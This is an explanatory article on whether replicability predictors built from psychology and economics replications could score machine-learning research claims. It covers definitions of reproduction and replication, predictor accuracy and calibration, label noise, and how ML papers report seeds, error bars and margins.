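# Can replicability predictors from social science score machine-learning research claims?

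## What is a replicability predictor, and what does it mean for a result to replicate?

A replicability predictor is a model that takes a published research claim, usually with the paper it comes from, and estimates the probability that the claim will hold up when tested on new data. Researchers have built several for psychology and economics, where models could learn from hundreds of published studies that large teams had repeated, recording which ones held up. Machine learning (ML) also has results that do not hold up, but its papers make a different kind of claim. No published study seems to have run a social-science predictor on ML papers, so for now there is only indirect evidence on whether the predictors would transfer.

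People want such scores because papers far outnumber retests. NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, accepted 1,427 papers in 2019 and set up a challenge for outsiders to check them, but only 173 entered it, according to Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) in *Position*. They also found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the ML and computer-vision conferences they studied. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that coordinates large replication projects, expects AI-generated research to widen the gap until evaluation, rather than production, limits the growth of knowledge. Automated research systems could plausibly use the scores too, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it. An AI agent that builds on published methods can rerun only a few of them, and a probability of replication would help it choose if it were accurate and quick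 to compute.

### Three ways of trying again

A *claim* is one testable statement in a paper, such as "method A beats method B by 2 points on benchmark C". *Reproduction* means getting the reported result again with the authors' data and code. *Reimplementation* means getting it again from the paper's description, without the authors' code. *Replication* means testing the same claim on new data, from new participants in psychology or from a new test set or task in machine learning.

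Other writers use these words differently, and some swap their meanings. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found that some authors treat "reproduce" and "replicate" as synonyms, some use "reproduce" for rerunning the original code on the original data, and others call that "replicate". The second usage is older than the third and goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 wanted his Stanford students to set up their theses so that a single command would rebuild the figures. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper, whose author gave little more justification than "I think it reasonable".

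The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science society, adopted the reversed meanings in 2016 for the badges it gives papers after their code and data are checked. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) switched the meanings back but left existing badges alone. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means that another team got the result with the authors' own materials, while the same badge from 2021 means that another team built everything itself. Anyone who collects badges as training data has to check their dates.

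The definitions of reproduction and replication above follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which distinguishes the two by whether new data are collected. Rebuilding a method from its description and running it on the old benchmark fits neither term well, so it needs its own term. (The ACM's current "replicated" badge marks this kind of reimplementation.) The Center for Open Science admits in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that it misnamed some of its own "Reproducibility Projects", which collected new data and were really replications.

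These distinctions matter because a result that passes one check may fail another. The best evidence on this comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to test claims from social and behavioural papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the original result for 74% of them, and precisely the original result for 54%. Of the 164 papers they tried to replicate, 49% succeeded. The two samples differ, so the gap between the percentages is only suggestive, but the programme's leaders also report that the measures of credibility are only weakly related. We therefore can't assume that a model trained on the outcomes of reproductions would also predict replications.

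### An effect in people and a win on a benchmark

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares how psychology and machine learning arrive at their claims. A social psychologist typically predicts the direction of an effect but not its size, for example that thinking about old age makes people behave as if they were old, and runs an experiment on a sample of people. The psychologist then computes a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect, and by convention treats the effect as real when the p-value is below 0.05. An ML researcher proposes a new method, runs it on a benchmark (a task, a dataset and a scoring rule), and claims that it scores higher than the *baseline*, the existing method it competes with.

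In psychology, replicating a result usually means that another team recruits new people, repeats the procedure and finds a significant effect in the same direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) applied this criterion of significance and direction to 274 claims in the SCORE replications, using either new data or existing data that the original studies had not used, and 151 claims passed. That 55% is a *base rate*, the share of claims in a population that succeed when retested. It depends heavily on the criterion for success. When the same team applied thirteen different criteria, the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

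In machine learning, it is less clear what counts as a retest. Rerunning a paper's code on its own data draws no new sample, so a different number can only come from factors such as random initialisation, software versions or hardware. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a number that is reproduced may be wrong, because the rerun repeats any errors in the code and data. Replication needs a new test set or task. One reasonable objection is that "A beats B on benchmark C" is a claim only about C, so a test on benchmark D tests a different claim. Hullman and colleagues would reply that researchers in both fields imply more than they measure, since a psychologist means the result to apply to people in general and an ML researcher means that A is the better method.

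Psychologists face a milder form of the same problem. Tyner and colleagues ask whether researchers replicating a 2009 political study today should use President Obama as the stimulus, as the original did, or the current president. The answer depends on which features of the stimulus matter to the claim, and they call the decision a "theoretical commitment". Replicating a benchmark result requires a larger commitment because machine learning has no agreed population of tasks from which to draw the next one.

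Machine learning also has no default rule for deciding whether a result has replicated. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 2 points and a retest finds 0.8. Semmelrock and colleagues, following earlier work by Gundersen, distinguish getting the same outcome from reaching the same interpretation. By that distinction, the retest supports the same interpretation but doesn't get the same outcome. The largest set of reimplementations that Hicsonmez and colleagues discuss is Edward Raff's attempt to rebuild 255 papers. He counted a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims checked out, and 63.5% of the papers met that threshold. A stricter threshold would have produced a lower base rate.

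### From a paper to a probability

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) built a predictor whose parts are easy to see. They started with 131 pairs, each an original finding from psychology or economics and its replication. They recorded many features for each pair. Some were statistical, such as the sample size, effect size, p-value, and whether the finding concerned one variable or an interaction between two. Others described the paper and its authors, such as citation counts and how the experimenters paid their participants. They also included facts about the replication that were known before it ran.

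Altmejd and colleagues then gave each pair a *label* recording the outcome of the retest, with 1 for a significant effect in the original direction and 0 for anything else. This gave 56 successes and 75 failures. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to part of the data and tested it on the rest. A single tree might branch first on whether the sample size is below some cutoff, then on whether the effect is an interaction, and end in a prediction. To score a new paper, researchers fill in its features and run them through the trees.

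Later predictors change how a paper is turned into input for the model. Youyou and colleagues converted the main texts of 388 replicated studies into numbers, fed them to a model, and then applied it to more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, object that the resulting scores also track language style, which has no causal bearing on whether an effect is real. In the public contest that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, teams received past replication outcomes and a set of new claims, and returned a number between 0 and 1 for each claim. They could use any automated method, including large language models. Human experts can also forecast replications, and Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, treat expert judgment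 as the main alternative to such models.

No predictor can be perfect, because the labels are noisy. Altmejd and colleagues give the example of an effect that is certainly real, tested by a replication with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Even a model that correctly classifies the effect as real and predicts a successful replication will be wrong one time in ten.

### Good rankings and wrong probabilities

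As a hypothetical example, suppose someone takes a predictor from a field where 75% of claims succeed and applies it to four claims from a field where 50% do.

| Claim | Outcome of retest | Predictor's score | Score corrected for base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | failure | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 3 | success | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 4 | failure | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains four pairs of a success and a failure. The original scores rank the success higher in every pair except claims 2 and 3, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75, close to the 0.77 that Altmejd and colleagues reported for their model.

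The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. The original scores give (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.6²)/4 = 0.275. Predicting 0.5 for every claim gives 0.25, so this predictor has a worse Brier score than a constant guess even though it ranks the claims well.

The predictor lacks *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Its scores average 0.75, but only half the claims succeeded. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe the same fault in medicine, where a model from a hospital with many cases of a disease overestimates the risk in places with fewer. If we know the new base rate, we can correct for the shift by converting each score to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplying by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Here the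 odds of success fall from 3:1 to 1:1, so each score's odds are divided by three. A score of 0.90, or 9:1, becomes 3:1, or 0.75. The order of the claims and the AUC stay the same, but the Brier score drops to 0.20. In a regression model, this correction amounts to changing the intercept, the first repair that Van Calster and colleagues suggest. It works only if the features provide the same evidence in both fields, which is doubtful for psychology and machine learning.

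The Center for Open Science reports that in the third round of the prediction contest, 61% of the claims in the top fifth of the scores replicated, against 29% in the bottom fifth, so the scores helped rank the claims. Yet only 8 of the 15 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25, after all of them had done so in the second round. The share of claims that replicated had fallen from 55% to 46%, and the organisers suspect that teams had anchored on the earlier figure. Anchoring can explain only part of the decline. If every score is nine points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.09², or about 0.008, which is enough to push a borderline team above 0.25 but not to explain the worst results. The third round also drew its claims from a different replication project, on health behaviour, and included only 41 of them.

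A Brier score of 0.25, which comes from answering 50% every time, is too easy a baseline in fields where the share of claims that succeed is not close to half. Answering with the base rate b every time gives a score of b(1 − b). For Raff's reimplementations, b is 0.635, so that score is 0.232. A predictor scoring 0.24 on those papers would beat the coin flip but do worse than giving every paper the same 63.5% chance.

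Both the correction and the comparison require an estimate of the base rate among ML claims, and checking calibration in detail requires even more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. For ML claims, that means at least 400 retested claims, all judged by the same rule.

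## How well do the predictors work on psychology and economics?

The published models for psychology and economics learned from only 96 to 402 retested studies. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on which claims they score. On studies that resemble the training set, they rank a study that replicated above one that didn't about three times in four, which is an AUC of about 0.75. On new claims from a wider range of social science, the typical AUC has been as low as 0.53.

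### Scoring a paper by its statistics

Altmejd and colleagues trained their random forest on data from four projects: the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, the Experimental Economics Replication Project, and two rounds of Many Labs, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments and pool the data. To estimate accuracy on unseen studies, they split the 131 pairs into five parts, tuned the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this with new splits until they had 100 scores. The model predicted 70% of the outcomes correctly, with an AUC of 0.77.

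Of the 131 replications, 75 failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right in 57% of cases. The model's accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher. With a cutoff of 50%, it correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes.

Most of the signal came from the original p-value, effect size and statistical power, the three most influential features, which are transformations of one another. A model with only the p-value and effect size lost some accuracy but still matched a linear model that had every feature. These features probably predict replication because journals mostly publish significant results, and a result that only just reached significance is more likely to be due to luck. Interaction effects also replicated less often (8 of 41) than other effects (48 of 90).

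Altmejd and colleagues chose the random forest by comparing algorithms on the same held-out data that they used to report accuracy, and they warned that this could inflate the reported accuracy. They therefore registered predictions for 21 more replications of experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* before anyone ran the replications. The model got 15 of the 21 right (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. That is encouraging, but with so few studies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. Its forecasts of effect size held up less well, with the rank correlation between predicted and actual relative effect sizes falling from 0.38 in cross-validation to 0.25.

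In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a finding replicates and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. On the same 21 studies, market prices missed the outcomes by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.35 for a survey of researchers and 0.43 for the model. Answering 0.5 every time would miss by 0.50. On an earlier set of 55 studies, the model had done slightly better than the market. Across four replication projects, the markets correctly predicted 73% of 104 outcomes, according to *Replication Markets* (2020). An inexpensive model built mostly on p-values and effect sizes therefore comes close to a crowd of experts who have read the papers.

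### Scoring a paper by its prose

Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, took nearly the opposite approach, discarding the measurements and using the words. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that researchers who have doubts about an experiment, even unconscious ones, may write about it differently, and that a model might detect the difference.

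To score a paper from its text, a model first converts the text into a list of numbers. An ordinary classifier then learns which lists tend to go with successful replications. One common conversion method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a paper and the fewer other papers contain it. Another, word2vec, represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The group's later model used both methods, with a random forest and a logistic regression as classifiers.

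In a conference talk on the project, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang (2019) described a model trained on 96 replicated studies and tested on 317 others from a range of disciplines, methods and topics. He reported that the model predicted replicability better than the papers' statistics or individual reviewers did. This is the closest the early work comes to a test of transfer, but the test used studies that people had chosen to replicate by hand, so it covers fields that already had replication projects.

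Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) then scaled the method up, training on 388 replicated studies and scoring 14,126 psychology papers. The University of Notre Dame, where Yang worked by then, wrote in *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* that the purpose was to help decide which studies to replicate by hand. On its training data, the model reached an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 68%. Youyou and colleagues had removed p-values and sample sizes from the text, yet papers with smaller p-values and larger samples still tended to get higher scores. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had found something related to the strength of the evidence.

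Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found 37 duplicates among the 388 entries in the training data, plus three papers with conflicting labels because one replication had succeeded and another had failed. Duplicates can inflate a test score if one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, because the model is then tested on an example it was trained on. They don't seem to explain the model's ability to predict replication, though. A model rebuilt on the original data had an AUC of 0.68, and a version without the duplicates and conflicting papers had an AUC of 0.76. The second version also had better-tuned settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the duplicates.

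Their objection about language style is harder to dismiss. They compared the model's scores for 100 papers with 220 measures of language, such as the number of nouns, and 75 of the measures correlated significantly with the scores. Chance alone would produce about 11 significant correlations. After a correction for testing so many measures, five correlations remained significant, including one with the number of named entities in the text.

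Writing style can help predict replication without causing it, for example if careless researchers also write in a recognisable way. But it can mislead when it varies for other reasons. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos point out that Youyou and colleagues assigned papers to subfields mainly by journal, and journals have their own length limits and house styles. A subfield could therefore get a low average score because of how its journals edit their papers. This weakness would matter far more for papers from another discipline, where nearly everything about the prose is different.

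A group led by the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett made this point about transfer more directly in a 2023 letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*. Her collaborators expanded on it in an essay, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They call 388 papers an extremely small training set and note that those papers are unusual, since most come from prestigious journals and someone thought each important enough to replicate. Many of the 14,126 papers the model then scored meet neither condition. The collaborators also warn that authors could game a text-based score, and they doubt that such models will ever be good enough for important decisions.

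Youyou and colleagues had tried to test for this problem by training on one subfield and predicting another. The critics answer that such a test leaves out the other differences, because both subfields come from the same selected pool of replicated papers. That objection seems right. Youyou and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023). According to the essay, the reply did not engage with the substance of the criticism, but this is one side's account. The dispute is partly empirical, and the way to settle it is to score new claims whose outcomes nobody has published.

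### Programs and people on the same claims

The SCORE programme made such tests possible by paying for both forecasts of replication and the replications themselves. It began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers (The New York Times, 2026). Human forecasters did fairly well. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% for one method of collecting their judgments and 78% for another, although each figure uses the performance metric most favourable to that method.

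Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the programme's three automated systems failed to distinguish replicable claims from non-replicable ones. This may be partly because their designers built them to predict human experts' judgments, and they matched the distribution of those judgments modestly well. Even so, the Center for Open Science takes the result as a reason for caution about the earlier successes.

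Researchers have since tested one of those approaches, the artificial prediction market, with human participants. Chakravorti and colleagues trained software traders on 402 replication outcomes, with 41 features for each claim. Each trader represents one training study and has that study's position in feature space. It buys only "will replicate" contracts if the study replicated, or only "will not replicate" contracts if it failed. For a new claim, the traders whose studies resemble it buy contracts, which moves the price. Training keeps the traders that make money, adds slightly altered copies of them, and removes the others.

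In April 2023, 97 researchers traded for real money alongside the software on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets matched or beat the software-only markets in most fields, except marketing and education. They measured error as the average distance between the final price and the outcome. In psychology, they also ran a market without software, which did much better than the hybrid, with an average error of 0.378 against 0.523.

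The markets look less accurate when judged by their final prices. The software-only market forecast success for all 30 claims, with every price between 0.61 and 0.76, as noted in a crowdsourced, AI-assisted review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints. Seventeen of the claims replicated, so that market was right 57% of the time, the same as always predicting success. The hybrid market was right on 16. The final prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the software-only market and 0.246 for the hybrid. Forecasting a 17/30 chance of success for every claim would also score 0.246.

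The prices ranked the claims slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.62 for the software and 0.65 for the hybrid, but with only 30 claims, neither figure is clearly different from chance. Psychology provided 252 of the 402 training outcomes, yet the software's average error was largest in that field. Five claims per field are too few to explain why, but the result doesn't support the idea that these traders do best where they have the most training data.

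### The public challenge of 2025 and 2026

The best evidence comes from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) and its later rounds, because many teams with different methods scored the same unseen claims. For each claim, teams received the article's metadata, the text of the result, and the effect size and p-value where available. One claim, for instance, was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). In the first round, teams could submit up to three sets of scores. The published comparisons use each team's best set, which makes every round look slightly better than it would if teams had to commit to one model in advance.

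| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

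The predictors failed in round 1. Every team did better than random numbers, which score about 0.33 on average, but worse than answering 0.5 each time. The scores were miscalibrated, and they also barely separated the claims that replicated from those that didn't. Claims in the top fifth of the scores replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53.

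This is hard to reconcile with the AUCs of 0.73 to 0.77 in the earlier papers, especially since the teams had hundreds of past outcomes to learn from. One plausible explanation is that the claims were of a different kind. Altmejd and colleagues worked with laboratory experiments, while the SCORE claims also include analyses of existing data, such as a regression of attitudes to the European Union on unemployment rates. If so, the critics' warning about moving to a different set of papers applies even within social science.

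In round 2, all 15 teams beat 0.25. About 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, against 33% of the bottom-rated ones, and the median AUC rose to 0.66. Newcomers can't account for all of the change, because eight of the teams had also taken part in round 1, where each scored worse than 0.25. Between the rounds, all the teams gained the 132 outcomes from round 1, which came from the same programme as the claims they now had to score. About a hundred labels from the population being scored may be more useful than several hundred from a neighbouring one, but the challenge did not test this directly, and the teams may also have improved their methods or used better language models.

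Scores centred on about 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and about 0.6 for claims that replicated, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The Center for Open Science said that models would have to score below 0.20 consistently before automated prediction could be a viable way to evaluate research.

In round 3, only about half the teams beat 0.25. To explain the decline, Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' report of August 2026, splits the Brier score into three parts:

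Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score from always answering with the base rate, and it hardly changed between rounds (0.249, 0.247 and 0.249). Resolution measures how far the replication rate differs between claims with high and low scores. It fell modestly, as the gap between top-rated and bottom-rated claims narrowed from 45 to 32 points. Tyner suggests that calibration may have mattered more. The replication rate still rose with the score, but less steadily than in round 2, and claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied.

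Confident mistakes of this kind are heavily penalized because the calibration error grows with the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the actual replication rate. If a team gives each claim in a group a 0.95 probability of replicating and 65% of them replicate, the miscalibration adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the average score for those claims. That is more than ten times what anchoring on the previous round's base rate could add.

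The replications in round 3 came from a project on health behaviour, but the drop can't be treated as a measure of the effect of domain shift. Health is not far from the earlier material, since health journals were classed under psychology in SCORE's sample. Six of the 15 teams were also new.

The small number of claims is also a problem. A perfectly calibrated model that only answers 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, but on 41 claims it would score above 0.25 about 8% of the time by chance. The top-rated and bottom-rated fifths contain only about eight claims each, so their replication rates are rough too. Having fifteen teams doesn't make up for this, because they all scored the same 41 claims.

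### How much the labels can settle

All these scores treat the outcome of one replication as the truth. Weighted by paper, about 49% of the SCORE replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found a significant effect in the original direction, 10% found a significant effect with the opposite pattern, and 40% found nothing significant. A predictor's training data usually groups the last two outcomes together as failures, although a clear reversal and an inconclusive result are very different evidence about the claim. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology at 49.0%, but chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

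The median SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But the median correlation in the replications was only 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with the median replication sample of 545 will find a significant result only about 65% of the time, so real but small effects are quite often labelled as failures.

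Other criteria for success don't solve the problem. The SCORE team applied 13 of them, and the median correlation between two criteria was only 0.51. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested these criteria in a numerical study modeled on the SCORE data. With typical sample sizes, none could reliably show whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the question.

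Noisy labels make a predictor look worse than it is. Suppose half the claims are true and a share f of the labels is wrong at random. A predictor with an AUC of A against the truth will then show an AUC of

0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)

against the labels. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect predictor shows 0.85, and one with a true AUC of 0.80 shows 0.71. Some of the gap between the published models and perfection may therefore be the fault of the labels. Noise can't excuse the first round of the challenge, however. To pull an AUC of 0.80 down to 0.53, 45% of the labels would have to be wrong, and then the same kind of labels could hardly have produced a median of 0.66 a round later.

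López-Nicolás also estimated the effect size from both studies together, correcting for bias in the original, instead of classifying the replication as a success or failure. The estimates were nearly unbiased in the numerical study, and on the SCORE data they were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, between 59.2% and 81.3% of the pairs gave evidence of some effect. Training a predictor on such estimates would avoid an arbitrary line between success and failure, but effect sizes are harder to predict. When Altmejd and colleagues forecast relative effect sizes for their 21 new studies, the model explained only 7% of the variation.

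## Which of their signals can be found in a machine-learning paper?

A predictor trained on psychology can score an ML paper only if the paper contains the predictor's inputs or something close to them. Most inputs have a counterpart, but ML papers often leave out the statistical ones, which matter most in psychology. The last column of the table is inference, since nobody seems to have measured these links in both fields.

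| Input | What it measures in psychology | Nearest counterpart in an ML paper | Same link to replication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | How surprising the data would be without an effect | Margin over the baseline divided by its standard error | Same direction, different shape |
| Sample size | Number of people | Number of training runs (seeds); number of test questions | Yes for seeds, but weaker |
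| Effect size | Difference relative to the spread between people | Margin relative to the spread between runs | Yes for modest margins |
| Main effect or interaction | Whether the effect depends on a second variable | A gain that appears only on some tasks or settings | Probably |
| Author and venue data | Experience, citations, journal | The same, with conferences | Unknown |
| Wording | Vocabulary and style | Vocabulary and style | Unknown |

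### Error bars and p-values

To get the equivalent of a p-value, researchers would train each method several times and compute

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores across runs and n is the number of runs. A larger t should favour replication in both fields. Most papers don't report enough to compute it.

The best measured rate comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models (LLMs) at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Papers that propose new methods may have a different rate. The coding was also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement across all questions was 0.52, where 0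 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives an older, rougher count based on a text search. Of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, a deep-learning conference, 174 had "experiment" in a heading, but only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval" and 11 mentioned terms from hypothesis testing. The search misses error bars described in other terms, so comparing this count with the newer one can't show whether practice has improved.

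Conference checklists look like a better source because authors must fill them in. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to conferences on natural language processing (NLP). One checklist item covered summary statistics such as means, variances or error bars, which authors seem to have reported more often after the checklist was introduced. Self-reports tend to be too high, though. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors said their code was available, while reviewers who checked could confirm only 27.7%.

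On the current NLP checklist, authors instead state whether they report descriptive statistics and make clear whether a number is a maximum, a mean or "just a single run". An author who ran an experiment once and says so can therefore truthfully answer yes. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of these checklists from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were yes, but that figure covers all 23 questions, so it is weak evidence about error bars. They also found contradictory answers in 15.5% of main-track checklists, for example where authors denied running any experiments and then described how they ran them. The collection could still be useful for prediction, because it links most answers to the sections that authors cited, and a program could analyze those sections instead of relying on the tick.

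Error bars are also hard to use when authors don't explain them. Under the conference guidelines reprinted in *ARA* (2026), authors should name the source of variation, such as initialisation or the split between training and test data, and say whether the bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error, so confusing them changes t by the same factor. In an earlier review of ML papers, *NIPS* (2018) found that none of the papers with confidence intervals cited or derived the method used to calculate them.

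Some authors think they have no uncertainty to report. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark for answering clinical questions, explains that most of the models gave deterministic outputs and that every model was run once, "consistent with standard practice for multi-LLM benchmarks". That is one paper's view of the norm, and it overlooks the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A deterministic model gives the same answers when rerun on the same questions, but its score would change with a different sample.

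This leaves a predictor with a missing-data problem. Altmejd and colleagues started with 144 effects and dropped 13 because of missing values. If only 16% of ML papers report the necessary statistics, the same rule would discard the other 84%. A model could treat the absence of error bars as a signal, but it couldn't learn from psychology data how that absence relates to replicability, because psychology papers nearly always report a test statistic.

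The link between p-values and replicability may also differ in machine learning. In psychology, a p-value of 0.04 is a warning sign partly because journals favour significant results. ML reviewers mostly look for a higher score than the baseline's, so a result whose t-statistic corresponds to p = 0.04 has probably not been selected for significance in the same way.

### Seeds are not quite participants

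Sample size has two counterparts because an ML paper can make two sorts of claim. The sample is the set of test questions if the paper claims that one trained model beats another, and the set of training runs if it claims that one *method* beats another. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends varying both the seed and the training data for claims about methods, because a gain might come from a lucky initialisation or a lucky order of the training examples, even when both methods use the same seed.

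Most papers that propose something new make claims about methods, so the number of seeds is the closest match to the number of participants in a social-science study. Test-set size is a less useful input because it is usually the same for every paper that uses a given benchmark, so it can't help rank those papers.

For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

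n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the gain. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, calculates that 16 seeds per method are enough to defend a gain of 5 points but that a 2-point gain needs about a hundred. Those numbers imply a σ of about 5 points. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) reached a similar figure by another route: its confidence intervals became trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. Its authors estimate that running that many would take at least 20 to 50 times more compute.

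*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classified 85 NLP articles that contained both "random seed" and "neural network", and judged that 48 of them used seeds in a risky way. Half of these relied on a single fixed seed, and the other half compared models using score distributions produced only by changing the seed. Only 12 of the 85 used seeds to test how sensitive their results were to the choice of seed, and the mix of risky and safe uses did not improve over the years. All 85 articles mentioned seeds, so NLP papers as a whole may do worse.

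More seeds should make a claim more likely to replicate, just as more participants do in a psychology study. But the number of seeds also depends on the price of a run. Single-seed results include both careless small experiments and very large training runs that almost nobody could afford to repeat. A model built for psychology would score both like a study of a handful of students, which is probably too low for some of the large runs.

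### Margins and interactions

Effect size corresponds to the margin over the baseline. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, the original effect size had a rank correlation of 0.26 with replication, and the effects in the replications averaged about half their original size. Psychologists standardise effects by the variation in their data, which makes different studies roughly comparable. ML papers usually report raw points, which aren't comparable. On ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds. Computer-vision researchers commonly accept a gap that size as significant, according to the paper. In the reinforcement-learning example above, a 2-point gain is 0.4 standard deviations. A predictor needs the margin divided by σ, which again requires results from multiple seeds.

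Even a standardised margin may be misleading when it is very large. Random variation rarely produces a gain of ten standard deviations, but an untuned baseline or leaked test data can, and the gain will reappear with every seed. So the chance of replication on a new test set could rise with the margin and then fall. Some effects in psychology are also implausibly large, which Hullman and colleagues attribute to small samples and the reward for surprising results. Larger samples tend to expose those effects, but running more seeds would not remove a leak.

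Interactions, which replicated much less often than other effects in Altmejd and colleagues' data, are easier to match. "Method A beats method B on long documents but not on short ones" is an interaction between method and document length. The researcher has to estimate a difference between two differences:

(A_long − B_long) − (A_short − B_short)

With n independent runs in each of the four conditions, the variance of this estimate is 4σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n for a simple comparison of A and B. Matching the precision of the simple comparison takes twice as many runs per condition and four times as many in total. Altmejd and colleagues also suspect that some psychologists who hoped for a general effect settled for one that was significant in part of the data. An ML researcher whose method fails overall can do the same by reporting the tasks on which it wins, so this signal should predict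 replicability in the same direction in ML as in social science.

In an *ablation*, researchers remove one component of a method and measure how far the score falls. Statistically this is a simple comparison, and running one may even be a sign of care, so anyone coding papers for a predictor shouldn't automatically code ablations as interactions. Neither of the two NLP checklists includes a question about ablations, so they provide no reporting rate.

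### Authors, venues and words

Author and venue data are the easiest inputs to collect for ML papers. *Perspectives from India* (Chakravorti, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction tool that combines such data with citations, statistics and features of the text. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, longer papers and those with more authors were less likely to replicate, and so were experiments that didn't pay participants for performance. But there is little reason to expect this pattern from psychology to hold in ML. ML benchmarks have no participants to pay, conference page limits make the main texts similar in length, and a long appendix may contain more checks.

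Altmejd and colleagues say that anyone worried about discrimination could remove the authors' gender and seniority from the inputs with only a small loss of accuracy, though other inputs might still carry some of the same information.

ML papers offer one detail of a different kind, a link to code. Magnusson and colleagues found that 45.9% of submissions claimed to have one, and that no other checklist item made a bigger difference to reviewers' ratings of a paper's reproducibility (0.30 on a five-point scale). The reviewers had not tried to reproduce anything, though, so their ratings measure only their confidence.

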